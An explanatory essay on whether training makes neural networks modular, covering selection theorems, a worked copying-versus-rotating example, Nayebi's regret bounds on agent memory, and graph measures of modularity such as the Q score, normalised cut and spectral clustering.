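# Selection theorems for modularity: whether training makes neural networks divide into specialised modules

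## Modules in neural networks and the question of where they come from

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into modules, parts whose elements interact more with each other than with the rest of the system. The human body is modular, for example, because it has a heart and a liver rather than one organ that does the work of both. It is much less obvious whether artificial neural networks, the programs behind most of today's artificial intelligence, are modular too. Engineers choose a network's overall layout, but an automatic training procedure sets the strengths of its connections, and any division of labour in the finished network usually comes from training. Researchers have tried to find out which selection pressures (features of training or evolution that make some internal designs more likely than others) lead to modules, and whether anyone can prove that a given pressure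 must do so.

The question matters most to interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) argue in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* that someone studying a modular system can work out what each module does and then combine those explanations into an account of the whole.

### How a network computes, and how training changes it

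A neural network consists of simple units, its neurons, which loosely imitate brain cells. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation. A popular choice of f leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With this f, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and no bias has an activation of 2 when its inputs are 3 and 4, and an activation of 0 when they are 1 and 4. A weight of zero is equivalent to no connection, and a weight far from zero, whether positive or negative, is a strong connection. Researchers can therefore treat a network as a wiring diagram and look for clusters in it.

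Neurons are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data (such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture), the output layer gives the answer, and the hidden layers between them do the intermediate calculations. In the simplest design, every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, so the number of connections grows quickly. Filan and colleagues trained some networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. These networks are small by current standards, but they start out with nearly 200,000 connections between their hidden layers, too many for anyone to spot a module by eye.

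The weights start as random numbers. To train the network, engineers define a loss, a single number that is high when the network's answers on the training examples are bad and low when they are good. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

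Here L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is its slope with respect to the weight w, and η sets the size of the step. Backpropagation computes all the slopes together by working backwards from the output layer. In practice, each step uses only a small random batch of examples, and training repeats the step many times. Nothing in this rule refers to modules, so a connection between two potential modules weakens only when weakening it lowers the loss.

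Genetic algorithms search differently, by imitating natural evolution. They score each network in a population for fitness, copy the fitter ones more often, make small random changes to the copies, and repeat. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) ran this cycle for 25,000 generations on networks that had to recognise patterns in an eight-pixel image, and measured performance as the share of correct answers. The mutations are random rather than guided by slopes, so only selection gives the search a direction. Mutations can also add or remove connections, whereas ordinary gradient descent only adjusts the strengths of existing ones. A pressure that produces modules under one method may therefore have no effect under the other.

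### Clusters of connections and divisions of labour

Published definitions of modularity mix two ideas, wiring and function. Clune and colleagues call a network modular if it has highly connected clusters of nodes with sparse connections to other clusters. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (2013), Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues also require the modules to have distinct functions.

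Structural modularity is the division of a network's connections into densely linked groups with few links between them, and a researcher can look for it in the weights without running the network. Local specialisation is the degree to which identifiable parts of a network each perform a distinct, comprehensible sub-task, and establishing it requires finding out what the parts do. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) describes a perfect case in which good performance requires every sub-task, a single group of neurons carries out each sub-task, and no group carries out more than one.

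A network can have distinct clusters of neurons without dividing labour between them. Suppose a network receives images of two handwritten digits and needs both to give its answer, and its neurons form two dense clusters with few links between them. The clusters might read one digit each, but if both receive both images and have enough neurons, each can read both digits and so do the same job as the other.

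Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found something close to this in small recurrent networks, whose neurons also feed back into one another from one time step to the next. When both modules received both digits, module size mattered, because the modules had to specialise once they were too small for either to read both digits alone. Béna and Goodman also tried an arrangement that seems to divide the work between the modules in advance. Each of two 25-neuron modules received its own digit, and to solve the overall task they needed, roughly speaking, to share one bit of information, whether a digit was odd or even. The experimenters varied the number of links between the modules and measured specialisation in several ways, for instance by training a separate small network to read the digits off each module's activity.

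Béna and Goodman measured how modular the wiring was with the Q score, which compares the number of links inside groups with the number expected by chance. For two modules like theirs, Q cannot exceed 0.5. Specialisation was weak even when Q was above 0.4, which by their formula means keeping fewer than about one in nine of the possible links between the modules. It rose sharply only when almost none of those links remained. Béna and Goodman call their setup a toy, and it doesn't show how often wiring and division of labour fail to match in large networks. But one counterexample is enough to make it unsafe to infer a division of labour from clusters alone.

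The opposite case, distinct jobs without clusters, needs only two neurons. If a network has to work out two unrelated quantities, u and v, from separate inputs and report each at its own output, one neuron could carry u and the other v (leaving the function f aside). But one could also carry u + v and the other u − v. The next layer can then recover u by halving the sum of the two activations and v by halving their difference, so the outputs are the same as before. Each neuron is now connected to all the inputs and both outputs, so the wiring can't be divided between the two jobs, and disabling either neuron spoils both answers. A researcher who accepts only groups of neurons as parts will conclude that this network is not locally specialised, while one who also accepts sums and differences of activations will find two specialised parts.

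Jerry Fodor's 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind* made the word "module" prominent in the philosophy of psychology. It listed nine marks of a mental module, the most important being that the module cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) gives the standard kind of evidence for modules: some people with damage to a limited area of the brain lose the ability to recognise faces but keep their other abilities, which suggests that face recognition has its own machinery. The entry also notes that the same circuitry could serve more than one function, so a function can have a definite location and still share it with others. Researchers who study artificial networks use a similar method called ablation, in which they disable part of a network to see which abilities suffer. They have mostly not adopted Fodor's full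 list, which includes, for one thing, innateness, whereas the modules at issue in a trained network are acquired.

### Organs, tangles and something in between

Living things have modules at many scales. *Evolution of Modularity*, a post by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, mentions proteins whose subunits keep their function when biologists fuse them to other proteins, and genes that can be manipulated to turn a fly's antennae into legs. Genetic algorithms imitate evolution, but according to the same post they produce a mess. Clune and colleagues had similarly reported in 2013 that attempts to evolve modular neural networks had failed, except where researchers used carefully constructed changing environments, mutations strongly biased towards modules, or networks that also learned during their lifetimes.

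This contrast was the starting point for a team at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. *Selection Theorems* (McDougall, 2022) presents the team's posts, which Callum McDougall wrote with Avery and Lucius Bushnaq under Wentworth's mentorship. (A selection theorem states what internal structure a selection process will favour in a broad class of environments.) The team's puzzle was roughly that organisms have distinct organs, while networks produced by genetic algorithms are almost uniformly interconnected, with every part doing a bit of everything. Modern deep networks, which have many layers and are trained by gradient descent, seem to fall somewhere in between. The team was not quite settled on this last point. At one stage it described current machine learning systems as highly non-modular, but elsewhere it granted that modern networks apparently show some modular structure.

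Evidence supports both descriptions. Filan and colleagues found that trained image classifiers were typically easier to divide into clusters than networks with random starting weights. The slightly earlier *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) examined networks whose weaker connections had been removed. It also found them more clusterable than at the start of training, but described them as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

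The three groups differ in more than the process that made them. The evolved networks in question are tiny, some with fewer than twenty neurons, while the trained ones have hundreds or thousands and often many more. Animals grow in physical space, where a long connection takes more material and energy. Size, physical constraints or the variety of tasks could therefore account for much of the contrast, in which natural evolution seems to produce modules, genetic algorithms don't, and gradient descent does only partly. Béna and Goodman also note that recent evidence has raised questions about how modular even the brain is.

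### Useful, present, favoured

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether modules would be useful to a network, whether trained networks have them, and whether training favours them.

There is direct evidence that modularity is useful. Clune and colleagues moved their evolved networks to a new task that combined the same sub-tasks differently. The networks that had evolved under a penalty on connections were more modular, and they adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others. But networks with high and low modularity could both achieve perfect scores on the original task. While the task stays the same, selection for performance therefore does not favour modular networks over others that perform equally well, and an advantage that appears only when the task changes can affect selection at most indirectly.

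Modules may fail to evolve even when they would give an immediate advantage. In *Why Don't the Modules Dominate?*, Qin, Gedeon and McKay (2018) took high-scoring non-modular networks from their simulations and cut every link between the would-be modules by hand. The resulting networks often scored even higher, yet the genetic algorithm had not found them. Qin and colleagues looked carefully for the reason but did not find a full explanation.

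Whether trained networks have modules has to be measured, and the tools for doing so are new. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes the search for areas of a network that specialise in particular tasks as still at an early stage in deep learning, though the idea has a long history in neuroscience. Finding modules also wouldn't explain where they came from. *In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks* points out that biologists often take a non-random pattern in a cell's molecular network as a sign that natural selection favoured it, when the pattern may be a by-product of other processes and have no function of its own.

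Modules in artificial networks may well be by-products too, because a process can favour modules without rewarding them. In the simulations in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010), gene networks became more modular as a side effect of selection for new patterns of gene activity. Friedlander and colleagues found that a common type of mutation, which adds a random number to the strength of an interaction, led to modules only in special situations. Whether modules appear can therefore depend on a technical choice unrelated to the task. Selection may not be necessary either. MIT's *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems* describes a model of grid cells, which help an animal map its surroundings and fall into distinct modules. In the model, gradual variation along one dimension of the brain and interactions between neighbouring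 cells are enough to sort the cells into groups with sharp boundaries, without a genetic programme to assign them.

Showing that training favours modules requires either an experiment or a proof. An experimenter has to train many networks with the pressure suspected of producing modules and many without it, keep everything else equal, and compare how modular the networks become. A proof has to show that the pressure must have this effect. Finding modules in a trained network or explaining how they would be useful does not show that training favours them.

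## Selection theorems and what one about modularity must prove

A proof that training favours modules would be a selection theorem. John Wentworth proposed a search for such theorems in *Selection Theorems: A Program For Understanding Agents* (2021), though modules were only a small part of his program. He wanted to understand agents, which are systems that take in observations and choose actions, such as animals, trading firms and game-playing programs. He asked whether agents have goals, what those goals are about, and whether agents contain a model of the world. To find out, he suggested studying the processes that produce them. If natural selection, machine learning or a competitive market keeps some kinds of agent and discards others, it may be possible to prove what the survivors have in common.

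### Wentworth's programme

Wentworth borrows the programming term "type signature" to describe an agent's internal design. A function's type signature is the kind of data it takes in and the kind it gives back, so "add 1" and "multiply by 2" have the same type signature. An agent's type signature covers its main components, what passes between them, and how this abstract description relates to the agent's neurons or circuits.

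*Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), a summary of Wentworth's ideas for newcomers, illustrates how selection could shape a type signature. An engineer has two prototype cleaning robots. One treats the current camera image as its entire surroundings, so when someone holds up a photograph of a different room, it behaves as if it were in that room. The other keeps a record of its surroundings separate from the camera image and moves to get a better view. If the engineer always builds on whichever robot cleans more reliably, later robots will keep such a record, even if the engineer never looks inside them.

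Wentworth sets few conditions on what counts as a selection theorem. It doesn't have to refer to selection, since we can also infer what selection is likely to find from a theorem about the best possible designs, or about most of the good ones. It can cover a single aspect of an agent. A typical theorem assumes part of the agent's type signature and derives another part.

The best-known examples are the coherence theorems. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny to swap a fruit for one they prefer. Starting with an apple, they can make three swaps and end up with an apple again, three pennies poorer. Their strategy is dominated because another strategy, never swapping, would leave them better off. According to the coherence theorems, anyone whose strategy is not dominated acts as if they were maximising expected utility,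 which means giving every outcome a number and every event a probability, then picking the action whose outcomes have the highest average, weighted by probability.

This only becomes a claim about selection when something removes the dominated strategies. Rohin Shah, in a comment under Wentworth's post, gives the example of evolution, which tends to favour animals that don't lose resources for nothing. *Understanding Selection Theorems* lists the other assumptions needed for a simplified version of the theorems. Selection must reward agents for accumulating a single resource, such as money, that anyone can measure and exchange. Every agent must have a set of possible states of the world, and every action must be a bet that may use up some of the resource now and return some later.

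Real agents often violate these assumptions. The physical world has no ready-made resource, and a theorem that derived the resource would be preferable to one that assumes it. Many agents also have internal states, so what they will accept depends on how they reached their present position. Wentworth tried to apply the coherence theorems to financial markets and failed. When he allowed for internal state, he got the weaker conclusion that an agent resembles a committee whose members have different utility functions. Such an agent avoids only those choices for which some alternative is better for at least one member and worse for none. He thinks humans lack a utility function because they don't satisfy the theorems' hidden assumptions.

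A more important gap for modularity is that the coherence theorems concern behaviour, so the utility function in them need not exist anywhere inside the agent. One agent could store probabilities and utilities separately and combine them for each decision, while another could store a list of what to do in every situation. If they make the same bets, a coherence theorem describes both equally well.

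Wentworth turned to this gap three days later, in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021). He was most interested in whether evolved agents have separate modules for their world model, their goals and their search for good actions. He thought large agents evolved in sufficiently complex environments do, but knew of no general theorem about it. He expected the proof to come from optima that are broad, meaning that small changes to the parameters do little harm, and robust, meaning that small changes to the environment do little harm. Selection is unlikely to find a design whose neighbours are all bad, and it tests designs on only samples of the environment, so both properties should be common among the designs it finds.

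For robustness, Wentworth pointed to simulations in which goals that varied in a modular way had produced modular systems. For breadth, he used a counting argument. A module may have many internal parameters but pass little information to the rest of the system, so many changes to those parameters won't affect what it passes on, and the system will keep working. Charlie Steiner objected in the comments that body plans seem to have evolved for roughly the opposite reason. A small mutation can add a whole body segment to an animal, so modules may be useful because they allow large changes that aren't automatically harmful.

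Wentworth also gave a calculation, and it seems to point the wrong way. Close to an optimum with two parameters, the loss rises by about

½(a·s² + 2c·s·t + b·t²)

where s and t are small changes to the two parameters. The numbers a and b give the steepness of the rise when only one parameter changes, and c is the interaction between them, which is zero if the parameters belong to completely separate modules. Wentworth correctly noted that the quantity ab − c² shrinks as the interaction grows, and he concluded that the optimum is broadest when the interaction is small. But the area of the region in which the loss stays below a given level is proportional to 1/√(ab − c²), so a smaller value means a broader optimum. If a and b are both 2, then ab − c² is 4 without interaction and 3 when c is 1, and the region is about 15% larger with the interaction than without it. The counting argument doesn't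 depend on this calculation, so it survives the mistake.

Reviewers on LessWrong, the forum where Wentworth posted, liked the programme. Vika called it one of the most useful directions in the foundations of alignment. DragonGod found it the most promising research of its kind but doubted that "agent" was the right category. Base large language models, for example, are powerful products of training that don't fit the traditional picture of an agent, and DragonGod wanted theorems about anything that an optimisation process produces. That broader version suits modularity better, since one can ask whether an image classifier has modules without treating it as an agent. Thomas Kwa, commenting a couple of years after the 2021 post, also thought the programme valuable, but said that he hadn't seen much research on selection theorems since and that the problem might be too hard for the field at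 that stage.

LessWrong's index page on selection theorems gives a similar impression. It lists twenty posts dated between February 2021 and January 2026. Only seven are from 2023 or later, and four of those explain theorems from outside the programme. The only title that mentions modularity is that of the introduction to the AI Safety Camp project. The index is incomplete, since it omits four other posts in McDougall's sequence about that project, but it includes no general theorem about modules.

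### What a theorem has to specify

Wentworth's definition is loose enough that two people could prove "a selection theorem for modularity" and mean very different things. Five parts of such a theorem determine what it would show.

- The class of systems, for example all networks with one hidden layer of a given width. The class has to include non-modular systems that could do the job. Otherwise the modules come from whoever defined the class, and selection has nothing to choose between.
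- The selection process. It could be gradient descent from random starting weights or a genetic algorithm with a particular kind of mutation. It could also be a simple threshold, so that every system with low enough regret counts as selected. (Regret is how far a system's performance falls short of the best achievable.) Thresholds make proofs easier, but they leave out everything about how the search got there.
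- The environment, which means the tasks and how often each one comes up. Wentworth wants results for a broad class of environments, so a proof about one task would be at most a start.
- The measure of modularity. The Q score measures the division of a network's wiring, for example, while a measure of local specialisation has to take account of what the parts do.
- The conclusion, which connects the other four. It is easy to prove that some good network is modular, because one can simply build it. A selection theorem has to show that all good networks are modular, or most of them, or at least that the selected ones tend to be more modular than they would be without the pressure.

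DragonGod compares the hoped-for theorems with a classic result about sorting. Any program that sorts a list of n items by comparing them in pairs needs, in the worst case, a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as n log n. An equally general result about trained networks would be valuable. But the sorting result only sets a minimum on the work a program must do, and two programs can both come close to that minimum with completely different designs. A modularity theorem must prove something about a network's internal organisation, so it has to assume more than that the network performs well.

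### Copying or rotating

A version of the earlier two-neuron example, in which the neurons carried either u and v or their sum and difference, shows the difficulty. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units and two outputs, and it must reproduce x₁ at one output and x₂ at the other. The hidden units are linear, so they pass on their weighted totals unchanged.

The obvious solution is to copy. One hidden unit carries x₁ and the other carries x₂, so there are four connections of weight 1, and the network consists of two separate chains. Another solution is to rotate the pair of inputs by 45 degrees and then rotate it back:

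h₁ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2  and  h₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

y₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2  and  y₂ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2

If the inputs are 3 and 1, the hidden activations are about 1.41 and 2.83, and the outputs are 3 and 1 again. The outputs also equal the inputs for every other pair. The copying network and the rotating network therefore have the same loss on any data, and no test of their performance can tell them apart.

Only the copying network is modular, at least if modules have to be groups of neurons. In the rotating network, disabling h₁ changes both outputs, from 3 and 1 to 2 and 2.

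Engineers often add a regulariser to the loss, a term that penalises some property of the network. A common choice, the sum of the squared weights, does not favour the simpler-looking copying network over the rotating one. The copying network has four weights of 1, so its sum is 4. The rotating network has eight weights of 1/√2 or −1/√2, each with a square of ½, so its sum is also 4. No network with two hidden units can do this task with a smaller sum, so both networks are optimal even with the penalty.

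Without the scaling by √2, the hidden units would carry the plain sum and difference of the inputs, and the next layer would halve the results. The total would then be 5, so copying would have the lower penalty. But a theorem must still cover the rotating network that does use the scaling.

Any other angle works as well as 45 degrees, as long as the second layer undoes the rotation, and the sum of squared weights is always 4. Each hidden unit carries a single input only when the angle is a multiple of 90 degrees, so the modular solutions are isolated points in a continuous family of equally good ones.

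In this example, plain gradient descent provably doesn't favour the modular solutions. If we rotate the hidden layer by some angle at the start and adjust the next layer to compensate, the loss stays the same and the gradients rotate with the weights, so each training step is a rotated copy of the original step. If the starting weights in each layer are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, every rotated start is as likely as the original, so no final angle is more likely than any other. With the penalty on squared weights, about one run in nine would end within 5 degrees of a modular solution, and the probability of landing exactly on one is zero.

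This proof relies on the hidden units being linear. With ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero, the rotating network makes mistakes. If its inputs are 1 and 3, the total for h₁ is negative, and the outputs are 2 and 2. When the inputs stay within a known range, biases can prevent these mistakes without any change to the weights. A large enough bias keeps the hidden totals positive, and the output layer subtracts it again. The mistakes are therefore not a strong reason to expect training to favour copying. Nonlinear networks lose the exact symmetry, so the proof about gradient descent no longer applies, but they can still perform well without modules.

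A theorem therefore has to assume something beyond good performance. It could add a penalty, such as one on the number of connections or on activity, that favours some equally good networks over others, or it could use details of the search. It could also measure modularity in the information a system keeps instead of in its weights.

### Bets, regret and memory

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, takes the last of these routes and cites Wentworth's programme. Nayebi points out that classical results show an agent can act optimally by keeping track of what it believes about its surroundings, but not that it must. Nayebi wants to prove what a competent agent has to keep, without assuming that the agent is perfect. One of the results, Corollary 3, concerns what Nayebi calls "informational modularity".

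The agent in these theorems sees only part of its environment at any moment. Its history, h, is everything it has observed and done so far. Suppose a robot has watched someone put a key into either the left or the right drawer of a desk. The drawers are now shut and the desk looks the same in both cases, so the robot has to rely on memory to know which drawer holds the key.

A test consists of a sequence of actions and an event that may follow, for example opening the left drawer and seeing the key. Given its history, the robot bets on whether the event will happen, then carries out the actions, and succeeds if the bet was right. Let p be the probability of the event and q the probability that the robot bets on it. Its chance of success is

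V = q·p + (1 − q)(1 − p)

The best strategy is always to bet on the likelier outcome. If m is the distance between p and ½, which Nayebi calls the margin, this strategy succeeds with probability V* = ½ + m. The normalised regret is the fraction of this best possible success rate that the agent misses:

δ = 1 − V/V*

Suppose people sometimes move the key, so the robot will find it in the left drawer with probability 0.75 if it saw the key go in there, and 0.25 if it saw the key go into the other drawer. The margin is 0.25 in both cases. A robot that makes the wrong bet one time in ten succeeds with probability 0.7 when the best possible was 0.75, so its regret is about 0.067.

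A little algebra links the regret to w, the probability of making the wrong bet:

δ = w · 4m/(1 + 2m)

The fraction on the right grows with the margin. Nayebi therefore picks a minimum margin, γ, and considers only tests whose margin is at least that large. For these tests, δ is at least w·c(γ), where

c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ)

For γ = 0.25, c(γ) is ⅔, so an agent with a regret of 0.01 on such a test makes the wrong bet at most 1.5% of the time. For γ = 0.01, c(γ) is about 0.04, and an agent with the same regret could make the wrong bet about a quarter of the time, because it loses very little by betting badly on something close to a coin toss. Nayebi also has to exclude evaluations in which the same bet is almost always right, because an agent could then score well by making that bet without knowing anything.

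Nayebi represents the agent's memory as M = f(h), which can be any summary of the history h, and assumes that the agent's bets depend on the history only through M. If the robot's memory is in the same state whether the key went left or right, it must bet on the left drawer with the same probability, q, in both cases. Its probability of a wrong bet is 1 − q if the key went left and q if it went right, which averages to ½ whatever q is. The average regret over the two histories is therefore at least c(γ)/2, or ⅓ in this example.

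Theorem 5 extends this to a whole collection of histories. Draw a pair of histories that end in the same observation, and draw a test. Call the result a confusion if the memory is the same for both histories although the right bets are opposite, each with a margin of at least γ. Then

average regret ≥ (probability of a confusion) · c(γ)/2

So if regret is low, confusions must be rare. This is a necessity result, and it covers agents that make random choices and occasional mistakes.

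For Corollary 3, Nayebi divides the tests into separate blocks, for instance one about keys, one about lamps and one about doors. Block i comes up with probability pᵢ. The average regret over all tests is the weighted average of the regrets in the blocks, and regret is never negative, so the regret within block i can't be more than the overall regret divided by pᵢ. Applying Theorem 5 inside the block gives

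probability of a confusion in block i ≤ 2 · regret / (pᵢ · c(γ))

If γ = 0.25, the regret is 0.01 and the four blocks are equally common, the bound is 0.02 / (0.25 × ⅔) = 0.12. At most 12% of the draws in each block can therefore be confusions.

With the same γ and the same regret, a block that comes up only 1% of the time has a bound of 3. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the corollary gives no information here. A tighter proof alone wouldn't solve this, because a robot that bets perfectly on everything else but has forgotten everything relevant to this block would add at most about 0.005 to its overall regret, even if the forgotten answers were certain, and its total would still be below 0.01. Lowering the rare block's bound to 0.12 would require a regret of 0.0004. The same problem arises with many small blocks. If all blocks are equally common, the corollary gives no information at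 a regret of 0.01 once there are more than 33 of them.

### What the bound leaves open

The corollary bounds the probability of a confusion, and a memory without modules can satisfy it. An agent could keep a complete record of its history, reversibly scrambled so that every part depends on every past observation. Different histories would still produce different states, so the memory would satisfy the bound in every block. With enough computing power, the agent could unscramble the record whenever it had to bet and achieve zero regret. The corollary therefore limits which distinctions a memory may lose, but it doesn't determine whether information about keys and information about lamps are stored in separate places.

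The proof doesn't depend on what the tests in a block have in common. One could divide the tests about keys, lamps and doors into three blocks at random and derive the same inequality for each block. A single memory satisfies the bound for every possible division of the tests at once, and it can't have a separate module for each block in all of them. A proof that block structure selects for modules would have to depend on tests relying on the same information within a block and different information across blocks.

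Even the distinctions an agent has to keep are fairly coarse. Nayebi proves that simple bets can't in general reveal an agent's predictions. If an event has probability 0.6 after one history and 0.9 after another, the right bet is the same, so an agent whose memory merges the two histories does just as well on that test. A better test offers the agent choices between the event and lotteries with different known chances of success. The agent's average tendency to choose the event over the lottery then estimates the event's probability. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the typical error is at most 0.15. This test still doesn't show how the agent stores what it knows.

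One could try to rule out the complete record by requiring the memory to be economical. Nayebi's Corollary 5 does this by assuming that the memory contains no distinctions beyond those the confident bets require. If two agents satisfy this condition and their regret on the same tests shrinks towards zero, each agent's memory can be translated into the other's without loss, at least for the histories in the evaluation. The corollary is about similarity between agents, but it could also look like a way to force a tidy memory.

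An economical memory need not keep separate facts in separate cells, because re-encoding it without losing information can mix them. Suppose a robot has to remember whether a key is on the left or the right and whether a lamp is on or off. One memory has a separate cell for each fact. Another has a cell for the key and a cell that is 1 when "the key is on the left" and "the lamp is on" are both true or both false, and 0 otherwise. Both memories have four states and draw the same distinctions, so both are as economical as Corollary 5 requires. But in the second memory, the robot needs both cells to tell whether the lamp is on, so damage to the key cell spoils both answers. This is the same problem as copying and rotating hidden units, but with memory cells.

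Nayebi's work is strong on the first three of a theorem's five parts. It covers a wide class of agents, uses low regret as an explicit selection criterion, and specifies what the environment and the tests must be like. Its measure, the probability of a confusion, is good for missing information but not for modularity, because a memory can score perfectly on it without having any parts. The selection criterion also ignores how training found the agent, so a proof based on it can't use any tendency that gradient descent might have.

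Nayebi makes larger claims in the paper's discussion, listing "modular decomposition" among several features that are "not merely architectural assumptions but consequences of task demands" and predicting that modular specialisation should emerge across different architectures as AI systems become more capable. The prediction may well be right, but Corollary 3 doesn't support it if "modular" means that a system has parts with separate jobs. The word "informational" makes the corollary's title more modest, but "no block's information gets lost" would describe the result more accurately. The empirical work that Nayebi cites there mostly compares artificial networks with the brains of animals and people. It bears on whether different systems arrive at similar representations, but two systems can have equivalent representations when only one of them is modular.

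## How modularity is measured

Most measures of modularity come from network science, which studies things like friendships and food webs as graphs. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) connecting some of them. In a weighted graph, each edge also has a strength. To apply these measures to a neural network, researchers must first turn it into a graph, which loses some information.

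### Turning a network into a graph

Filan and colleagues turn a network into a graph in which each neuron is a vertex. Connected neurons in neighbouring layers are joined by an edge, whose strength is the absolute value of the connection's weight. In convolutional layers, where filters slide across the whole image, each vertex is a filter's output channel instead of a single neuron. The graph leaves out the biases, the signs of the weights and the direction in which signals travel.

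The graph leaves out biases, so a dead neuron can look important. If a ReLU neuron has two inputs between 0 and 1, weights of 5 on both, and a bias of −20, its weighted sum plus bias is at most −10. Its activation is therefore always zero, but the graph shows two strong edges leading to it. The graph also leaves out the signs of the weights, which hides connections that cancel. If two neurons always have the same activation and connect to a third with weights of 3 and −3, together they have no effect on it, but the graph shows two strong edges.

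Connection strengths are partly arbitrary. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten does not change the network's output. But if that neuron receives its inputs from one module and sends its output to another, the link between the modules now looks ten times weaker.

Even for a single connection, a larger weight doesn't always mean more influence. In *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020) sent random signals through one connection and measured how much information about the signals reached the receiving neuron. For neurons whose function f squashes every total into the range from 0 to 1, the most information got through at a weight of about 2.7. With a much larger weight, most signals pushed the receiving neuron's activation almost to 1,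 so the activation carried little information about the signal.

### The Q score and the normalised cut

Once there is a graph, we can look for modules by dividing its vertices into groups. In *Modularity and community structure in networks*, Newman argues that a good division has fewer edges between groups than we would expect by chance. He explains that simply minimising the number of edges between groups doesn't work, because putting all the vertices in one group leaves no edges between groups. If we forbid that, the division with the fewest edges between groups will often split off a single vertex.

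The Q score, which Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, had proposed earlier, makes this precise:

Q = Σ [ e/m − (d/2m)² ]

The sum runs over the groups. m is the number of edges in the whole graph, e is the number inside the group, and d is the sum of the degrees of the group's vertices, where a vertex's degree is the number of edges attached to it. The squared term is the share of edges we would expect inside the group if we cut every edge in half and rejoined the halves at random. For a weighted graph, we replace the counts with total edge strengths.

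Take two triangles with one edge between them. The graph has seven edges, and each triangle contains three of them. In each triangle, two vertices have degree 2 and the third, where the joining edge is attached, has degree 3, so the degrees add up to 7. If each triangle is a group,

Q = 2 × [ 3/7 − (7/14)² ] ≈ 0.36

Moving one of the two joining vertices into the other group lowers Q to about 0.12, and putting all the vertices in one group makes it exactly 0.

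*Fast algorithm for detecting community structure in networks* reports that Q values above about 0.3 seem in practice to indicate real groups. That rule needs some care, because researchers usually report the highest Q they can find, and the best of many divisions tends to beat chance even in a random graph. A graph of only six vertices has 203 possible divisions, so researchers have to rely on approximate searches for larger graphs. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases for recurrent neural networks*, a 2026 paper on brain-inspired networks, uses a greedy search that starts with every vertex in its own group and keeps merging the pair of groups that raises Q the most. Newman's own method repeatedly splits the graph in two and stops when no split would raise Q. It exactly recovered the two factions of a university karate club that had broken up after a dispute,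 using only the friendships between members.

The normalised cut, or n-cut, compares the edges leaving each group with all the edge ends in that group:

n-cut = Σ (total strength of edges leaving the group) / (sum of the degrees in the group)

For the two triangles, the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29, and moving a joining vertex into the wrong group raises it to 0.7. A lower n-cut means the division is more modular. Filan and colleagues interpret the n-cut divided by k, the number of groups, as a probability. Suppose a group is picked at random, and then one of its edge ends is picked with probability proportional to the edge's strength. The n-cut divided by k is the chance that this edge leads out of the group, which is one in seven for the triangles.

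The two measures are closer than they look. If all k groups have the same total degree, then

Q = 1 − (n-cut + 1)/k

so for a fixed number of equally large groups, they always prefer the same division. They differ when the groups are unequal or when the number of groups isn't fixed. The n-cut of a random graph with k equal groups is about k − 1, so it makes no sense to compare the triangles' 0.29 with an n-cut for twelve groups. Filan and colleagues used twelve, and their simplest networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4 before any training.

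### Finding clusters with eigenvalues

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is also too hard to do exactly in a large graph, so Filan and colleagues use a standard approximation called spectral clustering. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) explains the method. We can give every vertex a number and then compute a total by multiplying each edge's strength by the squared difference between the numbers at its ends and adding up the results. The total is zero if every vertex has the same number. If the graph consists of two separate pieces, the total is still zero when all the vertices in one piece share one number and all those in the other share a different one. If a weak edge joins the two pieces, the total is small.

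A matrix called the graph Laplacian expresses this price. Its eigenvectors are the lists of numbers that the matrix merely rescales, and each has an eigenvalue, the factor by which the matrix rescales it. Von Luxburg proves that the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate pieces in the graph. In the version that adjusts for the vertices' degrees, two unconnected triangles have the eigenvalues 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5. With the joining edge they are about

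0, 0.20, 1.17, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.63

The second eigenvalue is now above zero but still far below the third. Its eigenvector has the values 1, 1 and 0.59 on one triangle and −1, −1 and −0.59 on the other, so the signs separate the triangles.

To find k clusters, the algorithm computes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues and uses them as coordinates, so each vertex becomes a point in k-dimensional space. An ordinary clustering method then groups points that lie close together.

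The gap in the eigenvalues also suggests how many modules there are. *Stochastic Parallelizable Eigengap Dilation for Large Graph Clustering* (2022) gives the general rule that a graph with k clear clusters should have k eigenvalues far below 1. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) applies the idea to networks that must learn four unrelated functions of their inputs, and treats eigenvalues near zero as a sign of clusters. If each function has its own module, there should be four eigenvalues near zero.

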